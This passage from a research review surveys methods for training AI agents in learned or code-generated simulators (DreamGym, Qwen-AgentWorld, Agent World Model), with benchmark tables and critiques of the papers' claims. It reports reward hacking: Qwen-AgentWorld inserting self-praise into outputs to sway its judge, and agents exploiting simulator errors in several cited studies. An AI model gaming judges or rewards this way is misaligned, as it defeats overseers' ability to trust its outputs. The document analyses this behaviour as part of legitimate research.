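| WebArena-Lite, Qwen 7B | 7.3% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

WebShop provides the best evidence that simulated practice works. Agents trained only in DreamGym scored nearly twice as high there as the imitation agents, and they either beat real RL or came within 3 points of it. In ALFWorld, the DreamGym agents scored 3 to 9 points below real RL, and two of the three did slightly worse than imitation, although the paper describes these results too as on a par with real RL. With PPO, DreamGym again trailed real RL in ALFWorld for every model.

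The paper's most prominent claim is that DreamGym outperforms all baselines by over 30% on WebArena, which is a relative gain. The body of the paper reports "success rates exceeding 30%", but the rates in its results range from 9.1% to 14.5% with DreamGym alone. With GRPO, the 3B model solved 22 of the 165 tasks using DreamGym and 12 using real RL, while the 8B model solved 15 using DreamGym and 10 using real RL. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, although DreamGym beat real RL in all six WebArena comparisons.

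The comparison also uses an unusually weak form of real RL. Chen, Zhao and colleagues could run only four WebArena servers, and so only four sessions at a time. They had to restart the servers by hand, and the benchmark's checker misjudged some results. They conclude that DreamGym is the only viable way to train agents with RL in such an environment.

An earlier paper, *WebAgent-R1* (2025), contradicts the claim that real RL is impractical in WebArena. Its warm-up on demonstrations, followed by RL directly in WebArena-Lite, raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 8.5% to 44.8%. DreamGym's agents based on the same model reached 9.1% with GRPO and 10.9% with PPO. The set-ups differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to support the claim.

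Another claim is that simulated training followed by a little real RL improves on real RL alone by over 40%. That figure must also be relative, because the largest absolute gain in any comparison is 10 points. It holds only on WebArena, where the relative gains over the weak baseline run from 59% to 127%. On WebShop and ALFWorld, results range from a slight loss to a relative gain of 15%. Those smaller gains are more convincing because real RL worked properly there. The 8B model's improvement on WebShop, from 65.0% to 75.0%, is substantial.

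Some of what the agents learned carried over between websites. Agents that trained in the simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated WebArena demonstrations, and the reverse was also true. Neither kind of training transferred well to ALFWorld's household tasks.

### How much real data DreamGym uses

The combined method uses 5,000 real transitions instead of 80,000, or about 6%, which is the basis for the claim that less than 10% of the real data is enough. The count starts after the simulator has been built. For WebShop, the simulator trained on 3,600 recorded rollouts, including 1,600 by people. The ALFWorld simulator used 5,200 and the WebArena simulator 4,800. At the paper's figure of roughly ten transitions per rollout, the full requirement looks different:

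| Environment | Transitions for the simulator | Later real RL | Total, compared with 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | about 36,000 | 5,000 | about 51% |
| ALFWorld | about 52,000 | 5,000 | about 71% |
| WebArena | about 48,000 | 5,000 | about 66% |

However, recorded data is often cheaper than live interaction. Developers can collect or download it once and reuse it for many training runs, without keeping servers available or resetting them. DreamGym can also work with less recorded data. On WebShop, a simulator trained on only 10,000 transitions still produced agents with a success rate above 50%. With a smaller simulator of 3 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 transitions, the success rate was about 55%.

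Much of the recorded WebArena data came from the best agents on the public leaderboard, and a stronger language model wrote the reasoning for every step. Some of DreamGym's advantage may therefore come from the skill of stronger models, and not only from what the recordings show about how the websites work. The imitation baselines don't settle this, because those agents didn't learn from the stronger model's explanations.

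Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report that DreamGym needed a third to a fifth of the time and computing of real RL on WebArena. That saving was again measured against a baseline with four servers, and would be smaller against a better-equipped one.

### What the parts of DreamGym contribute

Removing parts of the system shows that a plain simulator would have done much worse:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
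|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without the store of past transitions | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without reasoning before each observation | 55.8% | 7.3% |
| Without new tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |

On WebArena, removing either the reasoning or the new tasks left the agent at 7.3%, the same score the 3B model got with RL in the real environment. Removing the reasoning had the largest effect on WebShop, where it lowered the score by 8.1 points. Without new tasks, the agents improved at first but levelled off sooner, which fits the idea that they had run out of tasks of the right difficulty.

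The team also asked GPT-4o to rate 100 rollouts on a scale from 0 to 2. The simulator contradicted itself more often without the history of earlier steps. Without reasoning, its observations were less informative and contained more factual errors. These ratings are one language model's assessment of another's output. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for such simulators, identifies this circular validation as a problem and uses program-verified answers instead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not report how often their simulator's rewards matched the real outcome, which would be the most useful measure of its quality for RL.

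### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent trained in a text simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers did. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as a distinctive risk of learned environments, since a language model can invent a plausible but wrong response. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones because RL reinforces actions that reliably bring a high reward. If the simulated shop always approved a purchase without checking the size, the agent would learn to ignore sizes.

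Chen, Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that training in a sufficiently accurate simulator improves the agent in reality. With a maximum reward of 1, it takes this form:

real gain ≥ simulated gain − penalty for large policy changes − 2 × [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ × ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any action, and ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The effect of ε_R grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of ε_P grows with its square.

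For a task of about ten steps, γ is 0.9. Even if the rewards are perfect and ε_P is only 0.01, the last term is 2 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 3.6. The maximum reward for a task is 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. It becomes useful only when ε_P falls below about 0.003, and ε_P is the worst-case error, which could be close to 1 for something like a page of invented search results. The formula shows why long tasks are risky, but DreamGym's real success rates are much better evidence that the method works.

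Those success rates rule out a failure as complete as that of the early Doom controllers, but not smaller ones. Training on 5,000 real transitions after DreamGym raised success by 4 to 11 points on WebShop and 3 to 11 points on ALFWorld. Some of this improvement probably came from unlearning habits that had worked only in simulation, though the additional training could also have helped in other ways.

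In other experiments, agents have exploited learned simulators. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service-style agents with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user ran at a low temperature, which made its replies more predictable, the agents earned higher rewards and learned faster than with a more varied user. But their real competence declined because they had adapted to that model's way of speaking. Raising the temperature reduced the problem, as it had in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom.

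In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent practised a team battle game with ten heroes inside a learned simulator. It gradually learned to stop fighting, and its wins, kills and deaths in the real game all fell. No measurement inside the simulator showed the change, so the developers could detect it only by testing in the real game.

That experiment used the remedy Sutton had built into Dyna. The developers used the current agent to collect new data from the real game, then retrained the simulator on it to correct it in the situations the agent now reached. DreamGym also updates its store of transitions as the agent changes, but the transitions it adds during training are simulated, so they can't correct the simulator in this way. In Word2World's test with real search results, a single real page at the start removed nearly all of the inconsistency that had affected GPT-4o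 in the simulated shop, which suggests that developers may not need to replace much of the simulation.

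## Qwen-AgentWorld, one model that simulates seven kinds of environment

Word2World and DreamGym mostly trained a separate simulator for each environment. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-AgentWorld, one language model that simulates seven kinds of environment: terminals, software repositories, web search, external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The external tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets language models call services such as a database or the note-taking program Notion.

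The larger version has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The smaller version, whose weights Qwen has published, has 35 billion and uses 3 billion. Besides saving money, a simulator can produce situations that are rare on real systems or too risky to try there, and developers can request them in ordinary language. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, saving money is not the main reason to simulate environments that already exist.

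The team used the model to train agents in simulation. In a separate experiment, they trained an agent to make the same kind of predictions as the model and measured whether the agent then acted better.

### Building the simulator

The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions. The team ran agents in its own containers, browsers, desktops and Android virtual machines, collected public terminal recordings and tool logs, and reused rollouts from the development of other Qwen models.

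In mid-training, which the team calls continual pre-training, the model learned to predict observations without reasoning first. It also trained on specialised texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's records system, for example, requires some medical knowledge.

Many observations in these recordings teach a model almost nothing, because tools often just repeat what the agent sent. The team could not delete such turns, since later turns depend on them. It kept them as context and excluded most of their tokens from the loss. A program finds them by comparing words:

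overlap = share of the action's words that reappear in the observation

novelty = share of the observation's words that the action did not contain

Suppose an agent sends "note sales file missing" to a notepad tool, which replies "saved sales file missing". Three of the action's four words reappear, so the overlap is 75%. One of the reply's four words is new, so the novelty is 25%. The program classes this turn as an echo, and only 5% of the tokens in such turns count towards the loss. When the agent opens `report.py`, nearly every word in the reply is new, and all the tokens in that turn count.

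This rule finds new text, but new text isn't always useful, so the mask doesn't solve the problem that both PaW and Ran et al. addressed in their versions of ECHO. The paper reports no comparison without the mask, so the mask's effect is unknown.

Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to reason before predicting. A general-purpose reasoning model wrote three attempts for each of 10,250 situations. A judge model picked the best attempt, and the team kept it only if its score passed a threshold, which left 7,094 examples.

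Qwen-AgentWorld's reasoning can be elaborate. In one example, an agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and pipes the reply to a program that formats JSON, a common data format. Qwen-AgentWorld infers that the server never started because Node.js is missing, so the request returns nothing and the formatter fails with a specific error for empty input. In another, it correctly predicts that a file is 53 bytes by counting the characters one at a time, including the invisible line breaks, whereas a real terminal would report the size almost instantly.

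The last stage was RL with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, on 92,308 examples. The team took only one turn from each recording. When it took several turns, the examples shared long stretches of history, and training quickly collapsed.

### Rewards from a judge and from rules

During RL, a language model judges each predicted observation against five criteria: format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism, and a final one, called quality, that covers completeness and concision. It gives each a rating from 1 to 5. Some examples also come with a program that checks whether the prediction is correct. The two scores use the same scale:

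judge's score = 5 × mean of the five ratings

rule score = 25 if the prediction passes the check, otherwise 0

The team combines them at a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio is a weighting within each example, the reward is:

reward = 0.9 × judge's score + 0.1 × rule score

A prediction with a mean rating of 4 then earns 18 + 2.5 = 20.5 if it passes the check and 18 if it fails. The model could recover the 2.5 points it loses by failing if it got the judge to raise its mean rating by a little over half a point.

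The model learned to influence the judge. It inserted praise for its own output into the simulated observations, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

The rule checks were one of the team's remedies, because praise cannot change their result. The team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the session fully determines the answer, such as when an agent reads a file it has just written. It sent the judge only the text marked as the prediction, without the reasoning that came before it.

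Two simpler rewards had worked less well. In the first, a judge decided whether the new prediction was closer to the real observation than a prediction from the model's initial version, and training progressed slowly. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This reward hardly worked because the judge's choice became arbitrary when the prediction was nearly identical to the real output.

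### Fidelity on AgentWorldBench and in outside tests

The team built AgentWorldBench to measure fidelity. It contains 2,170 steps from real rollouts by five models on nine established agent benchmarks. For each step, the simulator receives the true history and the agent's action and predicts the next observation. GPT-5.2 rates this prediction against the real observation on the same five criteria, and the ratings are converted to a score from 0 to 100. Details that no simulator could predict, such as process numbers, only have to be plausible.

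| Environment | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5, 35B | Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | Qwen3.5, 397B | Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 70.10 | 69.90 | 57.87 | 64.79 | 68.31 | 68.24 |
| Search | 37.26 | 29.30 | 25.98 | 36.69 | 30.81 | 37.82 |
| Terminal | 53.69 | 57.51 | 46.13 | 53.96 | 55.30 | 57.73 |
| Software | 66.29 | 64.55 | 47.58 | 65.63 | 64.44 | 68.49 |
| Android | 60.00 | 61.74 | 53.18 | 58.17 | 54.90 | 60.20 |
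| Browser | 51.80 | 51.42 | 47.10 | 49.55 | 48.55 | 50.98 |
| Desktop | 68.58 | 70.20 | 56.27 | 65.92 | 60.85 | 67.89 |
| Overall | 58.25 | 57.80 | 47.73 | 56.39 | 54.74 | 58.71 |

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld had the highest overall score, but its lead of 0.46 points over GPT-5.4 is too small to establish a ranking, and the paper gives no margins of error. The improvement over the ordinary Qwen3.5 models is clearer, at 8.7 points for the smaller version and 4.0 for the larger. Search was the weakest area for every model, since a simulator cannot work out what is on the live web from a query. Word2World's simulators failed on the shop's search pages for the same reason.

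Qwen-AgentWorld also had an advantage on this benchmark because its RL stage rewarded the same five criteria. In a separate set of tests, programs checked whether a simulator follows instructions, reproduces errors and keeps track of earlier changes. GPT-5.4 led with 72.9%. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 67.1% and came fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, although the paper's text puts it second. It improved on the ordinary 397B model's overall score of 60.0%, but did worse on search, scoring 59.0% compared with 63.5%.

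Another experiment tested whether learning to simulate one environment helps a model simulate others. The team took a 35B checkpoint without any world-model training and ran the RL stage on terminal data alone. Its AgentWorldBench score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software and 5.0 on tools. The team concludes that the model learned general principles of how environments respond. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn such principles. The model may mainly have learned to answer in the role of an environment, in a form that the judge rates highly.

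Newer general models have outscored Qwen-AgentWorld on parts of its benchmark. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, tested two of them on four of the seven environments. With only the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash scored 60.65 on terminals, above the larger Qwen-AgentWorld's 57.73, but 63.50 on software, below Qwen's 68.49.

Long and colleagues then gave both general models a reference book compiled from past rollouts and a running record of the simulated environment's state. With this system, called Trace2Env, both models beat Qwen's published scores in all four environments without any training. For software and Android, the reference books were compiled from other rollouts in the benchmark, so the general models had information that Qwen-AgentWorld lacked.

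The released 35B model did poorly on a harder test from Patronus AI, which develops a competing world model. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 predictions, with correct answers obtained by running each action in real software. Qwen-AgentWorld got 14.5% right and ranked 15th, close to the general models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra led with 49.6%, and Patronus's model came 19th with 5.2%.

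Many of the GlobeBench questions require a model to track a hidden value through hundreds of earlier steps, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. When an action also affected objects it did not name, the average success rate across all models was 5.1%. Saban and colleagues did not test the 397B version or the smaller version's base model, so their result does not show how much the world-model training helped.

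Both benchmarks supply the true history at every step, so neither measures how a simulator's own errors accumulate. Long and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with a general model that simulated the game from a prompt. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but only 3% of the tasks succeeded when they replayed its actions in the real game.

### Practice on simulated office work

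The team's first experiment in agent training used OpenClaw, an open-source platform on which agents handle users' email, schedules, files and code. The team had not trained Qwen-AgentWorld on OpenClaw. They took the starting conditions and user requests from a small set of real rollouts, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated tasks. Each task had a list of requirements the agent had to meet by the end.

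A 35B Qwen3.5 agent trained on these tasks with RL, taking up to 50 steps per task. The table compares simulators by the agent's scores on two benchmarks of such work:

| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Practice in Qwen-AgentWorld raised the scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points, while practice in the general model had little effect. The specialised training therefore seems to have made the simulator more useful. The team did not train an agent in real OpenClaw environments, so the experiment does not show whether training in the simulator works as well as training on the real platform.

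### Making the simulation deliberately difficult

Developers can add instructions that change how Qwen-AgentWorld responds. In one example, they tell it to simulate a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs a large software package, the download should finish but unpacking should fail with a "no space left" error. The agent then has to diagnose a problem it might rarely meet on a real machine.

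The team tested such instructions on agents that use tools through MCP. The instructions introduced occasional errors, split results across several pages, withheld intermediate results or made part of a batch operation fail. The agent was again a 35B Qwen3.5 model, this time an internal checkpoint that had gone through general fine-tuning. The two benchmarks, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, consist of tasks with many steps in real software:

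| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Ordinary simulation had little effect and slightly lowered the score on Tool Decathlon. Controlled simulation raised the MCPMark score by 12.3 points, equivalent to about 16 of the benchmark's 127 tasks. The gains came mainly on tasks involving files, databases and Notion, while the GitHub score did not change.

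The added difficulty may not have caused the gains, because the control instructions also specified how the simulator should format its replies and what final state would count as success. The paper attributes the poor result of ordinary simulation to a lack of such grounding. The controlled environments were therefore both harder and better specified, and no experiment separates the two effects. A further experiment could separate them by giving the simulator the same information about formats and final states without adding errors or withholding results.

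### Invented worlds for search agents

A simulator that invents search results about real people and companies may teach a search agent falsehoods. The agent may also answer questions about them from memory and never learn to search well. The Qwen team avoided both problems by setting its search tasks in fictional worlds.

A group of language-model agents built 1,000 of these worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. The agents start from real documents on a subject, design a database and fill it with invented facts. A database query produces an answer, and the agents write a question to fit it. One world contains a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market, with real brands but invented phone models. When the search agent enters a query, Qwen-AgentWorld writes results that agree with the world's invented facts.

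The simulator also had instructions to write search snippets, the short extracts under each result, that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open the page with a separate extraction tool to get the full information. Qwen-AgentWorld had been trained to withhold answers, using search examples that included the question, the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it.

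The team then tested the agents on WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent searches the real web and fills in a table. The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of submitted cells that are correct, with recall, the share of required cells that the agent got right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a table needs 100 cells and an agent fills in 80, of which 60 are correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 66.7%. A stricter version counts only complete rows.

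| Agent | F1 by cell, before | F1 by cell, after | F1 by row, before | F1 by row, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 34.0 | 50.3 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 70.1 | 74.0 | 45.7 | 51.7 |

The agents improved at searching the real web even though every fact in their training was invented. On WideSearch, the smaller agent gained 16.3 points, and the larger one, which started from a much higher score, gained 3.9. This is the paper's strongest evidence that skill can transfer from simulation. The invented facts could not have helped on WideSearch, so the agents must have learned something about how to search.

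### Simulated and live search compared

The team also trained the 35B agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation reached an F1 of 50.3, compared with 45.6 for the one trained on live search.

The agents' tool use suggests why. Both learned to search less, going from about 5 queries per task to about 3.5. But the agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent trained on live search went from 2.5 to 1.5. Real snippets often contained enough information for the training task, so the second agent learned that it could usually skip the page. That habit hurts performance on WideSearch, where filling in a complete table often requires details from the page.

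On this explanation, training in the simulated environment worked better than training in the live one because the simulation was less realistic. Its snippets were less informative than a search engine's, so the agent learned to be thorough. Similarly, Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers did best in the real game after training in a simulator with unusually erratic fireballs.

The result does not show that a simulator was necessary. Shortening the snippets from a live search engine before the agent sees them would create the same incentive to open pages, but the team did not try this.

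The two agents also must have trained on different questions, since the invented ones have no answers on the real web. The paper does not describe the questions in the live run. If they were easier or needed fewer facts, that could explain part of the gap, regardless of where the search results came from. Training also lasted only sixty steps, and the live agent might have caught up later.

### Whether the agent learned from a larger model's knowledge

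In the OpenClaw and tool-use experiments, an agent with 35 billion parameters was trained in a simulator with 397 billion. Some of the agent's improvement may therefore come from knowledge transferred from the larger model. Even if RL never trains the agent to copy the simulator's text, the simulator determines which actions appear to work. For instance, an agent that practises on a simulated database can pick up the simulator's knowledge of databases.

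Such a transfer may suit a developer who wants a better small agent. It is a bigger concern for improving the strongest models, which have no larger model to learn from.

Practice in environments simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus barely helped the agent, which is some evidence that a capable simulator is not enough by itself. But Qwen3.6-Plus was also a worse simulator than the ordinary 397B Qwen3.5, scoring 50.8 on AgentWorldBench compared with 54.7. The team did not train an agent with the ordinary 397B model, which would have been a better control because it is the same size as the specialised simulator and has much of the same knowledge.

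The large search agent provides stronger evidence against the rival explanation. It had 397 billion parameters, as many as the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld, yet it still gained 3.9 points by cell and 6.1 by row, so a difference in model size cannot explain its gains. But the simulator had trained on millions of interactions that the agent had not, so it may still have had knowledge to pass on. The smaller agent's gain of 16.3 points could include more knowledge transferred from the simulator, although that agent also had more room to improve.

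In the tool-use experiment, the Qwen team based the simulated tasks on successful rollouts by two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the simulator's instructions described the state the agent had to reach. The team says it used no outputs from external API services to train Qwen-AgentWorld itself, but that statement does not cover the tasks on which the agents later practised.

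*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does without the larger simulator. A single model makes a tool call, writes the tool's reply itself and then continues with the task. RL trains the model in both roles, as agent and as simulator, according to whether the task succeeds. This training raised an 8B Qwen3 model's average score on three agent benchmarks from 28.5 to 32.9, but a 4B model's only from 26.4 to 27.1.

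These gains suggest that simulated practice can help without a larger model simulating the environment. However, Xu and colleagues used a 30B model to judge the attempts, so a larger model still influenced the training through the reward. The method also risks teaching the model to write simulated replies that make tasks too easy, since those replies earn a higher reward when the task succeeds.

### Prediction as the agent's own training

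The team's other use of world modelling resembles RWML. It took the internal 35B checkpoint and trained it with RL to predict observations, with no tool calls and only one prediction per example. It then tested the same model as an agent, without further training. Scores improved on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After prediction training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
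| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (F1 by cell) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (personal and office tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (personal and office tasks) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (tool use) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The last three benchmarks involve kinds of task that were absent from the prediction training. On BFCL v4, the largest gains were 15.5 points on web search and 13.1 points on multi-turn conversations. Two of the simpler categories of tool call gained about 2 points each. The improvement is broader than in the studies of Early Experience or RWML, and the model is much larger.

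The team argues that the agent had learned to predict the result of an action before taking it. In one example, from Terminal-Bench, the agent must configure a mail server. Postfix, the mail delivery program, has to pass messages for a mailing list to another program, Mailman. The agent encountered the same error before and after the training, when Postfix rejected the list's address as unknown.

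Before training, the agent predicted that Postfix would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After training, the agent correctly predicted that Postfix would reject the address before choosing a route. The agent added the mailing list's addresses to the table of known recipients and passed all the tests.

The team also compared explicit predictions in the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with what the terminal returned. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after training. This shows that the agent used its new skill while working on tasks, which most of the earlier studies did not check. But the measurement covers only the turns on which the agent chose to make a prediction, and the trained agent may have made different, possibly easier, predictions. The increase also does not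 establish that better predictions caused the higher scores, since an agent that reasons more carefully could improve at both.

The larger problem is that the experiment compares a model trained with RL against a baseline checkpoint that had been fine-tuned but had no comparable RL stage. The released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had no world-model training, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench in the OpenClaw experiment. Prediction training brought the baseline checkpoint to 64.9 and 49.4, about the same as the released model.

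The gains are still notable because the training used single predictions, while the agents take many steps. But Qwen-AgentWorld calls this stage a warm-up, which is useful only if some of its benefit remains after further training, and the paper does not report results after later RL on agent tasks. In Early Experience, such RL nearly halved the advantage on WebShop. Qwen-AgentWorld cites Microsoft's ECHO as independent support, but in ECHO's main comparison both agents trained with task rewards.

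No outside group appears to have repeated either of Qwen's agent-training experiments since June. The closest independent check on this one is *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, which found that small models became better agents even when training rewarded them for matching the wrong observations. Random rewards also increased the share of tasks a model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

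That study did not test Qwen-AgentWorld. A 35B model that trains on seven kinds of environment may learn more from the content of its predictions than a small model does from a text game. To find out, the Qwen team would have to repeat the RL stage with observations taken from unrelated steps, and train another copy of the checkpoint with the same amount of RL on a different task, such as mathematics.

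## Agent World Model, which writes training environments as programs

Qwen-AgentWorld generates every reply that the agent reads. A language model can instead write the environment once, as a program with a database, and the program then produces the replies. If the agent cancels an order in a simulated shop, the database records the cancellation, so the order stays cancelled and a verifier can check it afterwards.

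In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of environments as programs. Their pipeline, AWM, produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, which they released with the code. AWM uses programs where Word2World and DreamGym used a text simulator, so despite its name, it involves no learned model of an environment.

### From a scenario to a verifier

GPT-5 does the writing. It starts from the names of 100 popular websites and expands them into 1,000 descriptions of sites and apps. A filter keeps those whose users mainly create, look up, change and delete records, and removes near-duplicates. For an online shop, the remaining stages might produce the following:

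| Stage | What GPT-5 writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten requests a user might make | "Cancel order 17" |
| Database | The tables those tasks need | An `orders` table with a `status` column |
| Sample data | Records that make each task possible | Order 17, a desk lamp, `pending` |
| Tools | Python functions the agent can call | `list_orders`, `cancel_order` |
| Verifier | Code that compares the database before and after | Order 17 went from `pending` to `cancelled` |

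The tasks come before the database because they determine which tables it needs. GPT-5 also specifies all the tools before it writes their code, because generating thousands of lines at once often gave inconsistent results. If the code fails to run, the pipeline sends the error message back to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and costs less than a dollar to generate.

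GPT-5 uses the transcript and the findings of the verifier's code to judge whether the agent completed the task (a reward of 1), completed part of it (0.1) or failed (0). A malformed tool call ends the rollout with a reward of −1.

Wang and colleagues give two examples of why they combine code that checks the database with a reading of the transcript. In one rollout, the database was the same before and after, so the code reported a failure, although the transcript showed that the agent had succeeded. In another, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Every later call succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the database showed that the event the user meant had not changed.

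### Results outside the training environments

The team used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the environments. For comparison, it trained the same models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the environment. It also tested models trained in EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 environments written as code. None of AWM's training tasks came from the test benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, MCP-Universe, uses real MCP servers for tasks such as financial analysis and navigation.

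| Benchmark and model | No extra training | GPT-5 as simulator | EnvScaler | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-Bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-Bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-Bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
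| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

AWM beat the simulated environment in all nine comparisons, but the margins varied widely. On MCP-Universe, the 4B model's lead was one task out of 179. EnvScaler did better than AWM on τ²-Bench, possibly because it started from existing task sets that may overlap with that benchmark.

The large gains on BFCLv3 came mostly from easy tasks. The 8B model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Some of the gain may reflect practice with the format, because the tests required agents to reach every tool through the same two general commands that AWM had trained them to use, with a penalty for mistakes.

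Wang and colleagues attribute AWM's advantage over the simulator to the consistency of code. Their own test of the verifier suggests that the reward mattered more. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 as simulator | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| AWM, judged from the transcript alone | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
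| AWM, judged by code alone | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| AWM, judged from both | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

When the judge saw only the transcript, agents trained in the coded environments did about as well as those trained in the simulated ones. The simulated environments have no database to inspect, so their rewards presumably also came from a transcript. This suggests that code helps mainly by letting a verifier check what really happened.

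The gains also depended on limiting how much history the agent saw during training. AWM normally shows the agent only its most recent turns, both in training and in tests. When trained on full histories instead, the 4B model scored 55.4 on BFCLv3 and 15.9 on τ²-Bench, almost the same as without any training.

The comparison also doesn't show whether code is better than a good simulator, because GPT-5 had no special training as one. Such training seemed to matter in both Word2World and the Qwen team's experiments. Nobody has yet trained the same agent on the same tasks in AWM and in a specialised simulator such as Qwen-AgentWorld.

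### Cost, bugs and what code cannot imitate

Environments written as code are clearly cheaper to run than ones simulated by a language model. Each training step uses 1,024 rollouts of up to 20 turns, so a simulator using GPT-5 could need as many as 20,480 replies from it. AWM's programs respond by querying a database, and GPT-5 judges each rollout once at the end, which costs about $1.80 per training step. Resetting an environment only requires restoring its database.

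An environment written as a program behaves consistently, even when its code is wrong. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments and found at least one bug in 74. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, but bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, compared with 57% in EnvScaler. About 4% of rollouts hit an error during training. A faulty `cancel_order` function, for example, fails the same way in every rollout, so RL can teach the agent to work around a fault that real shops don't have.

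Environments written as code cover fewer domains than learned simulators can. AWM instructs GPT-5 to exclude news sites, encyclopedias, search engines, translation and chatbots, because a program can't produce a useful article or a realistic ranking of search results. It can imitate a music service's playlists but not its recommendations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes using a learned simulator instead of code as trading determinism for generality. Its simulator covers search engines and real MCP servers that would be impractical to write as code, though it was least accurate on search.

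AWM leaves out some situations that code could handle. Its tasks assume that the user has already logged in, so agents don't learn to respect access controls. They also get no practice at refusing requests. On BFCLv3's tests of recognising when no available tool fits, the 8B model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably because the format reward always encouraged it to call a tool.

### Whole computers in Agent World Model in the Wild

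The 8B model never solved 23.7% of AWM's tasks during training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of difficulty, but some of those tasks may have been impossible. AWM's successor, *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), generates tasks that span a whole personal computer and addresses this problem by accepting a task only after an agent has completed it.

A system called WildAWM generates a fictional person with a job, contacts and ongoing projects, then fills in that person's computer one day at a time. An open model, GLM-5.2, writes programs that add each day's messages, orders and files. The system keeps a day only if running its program twice gives the same result. By the last day, an average computer holds about 50 local files and 170,000 database records. The environment also includes copies of 15 real websites, with images.

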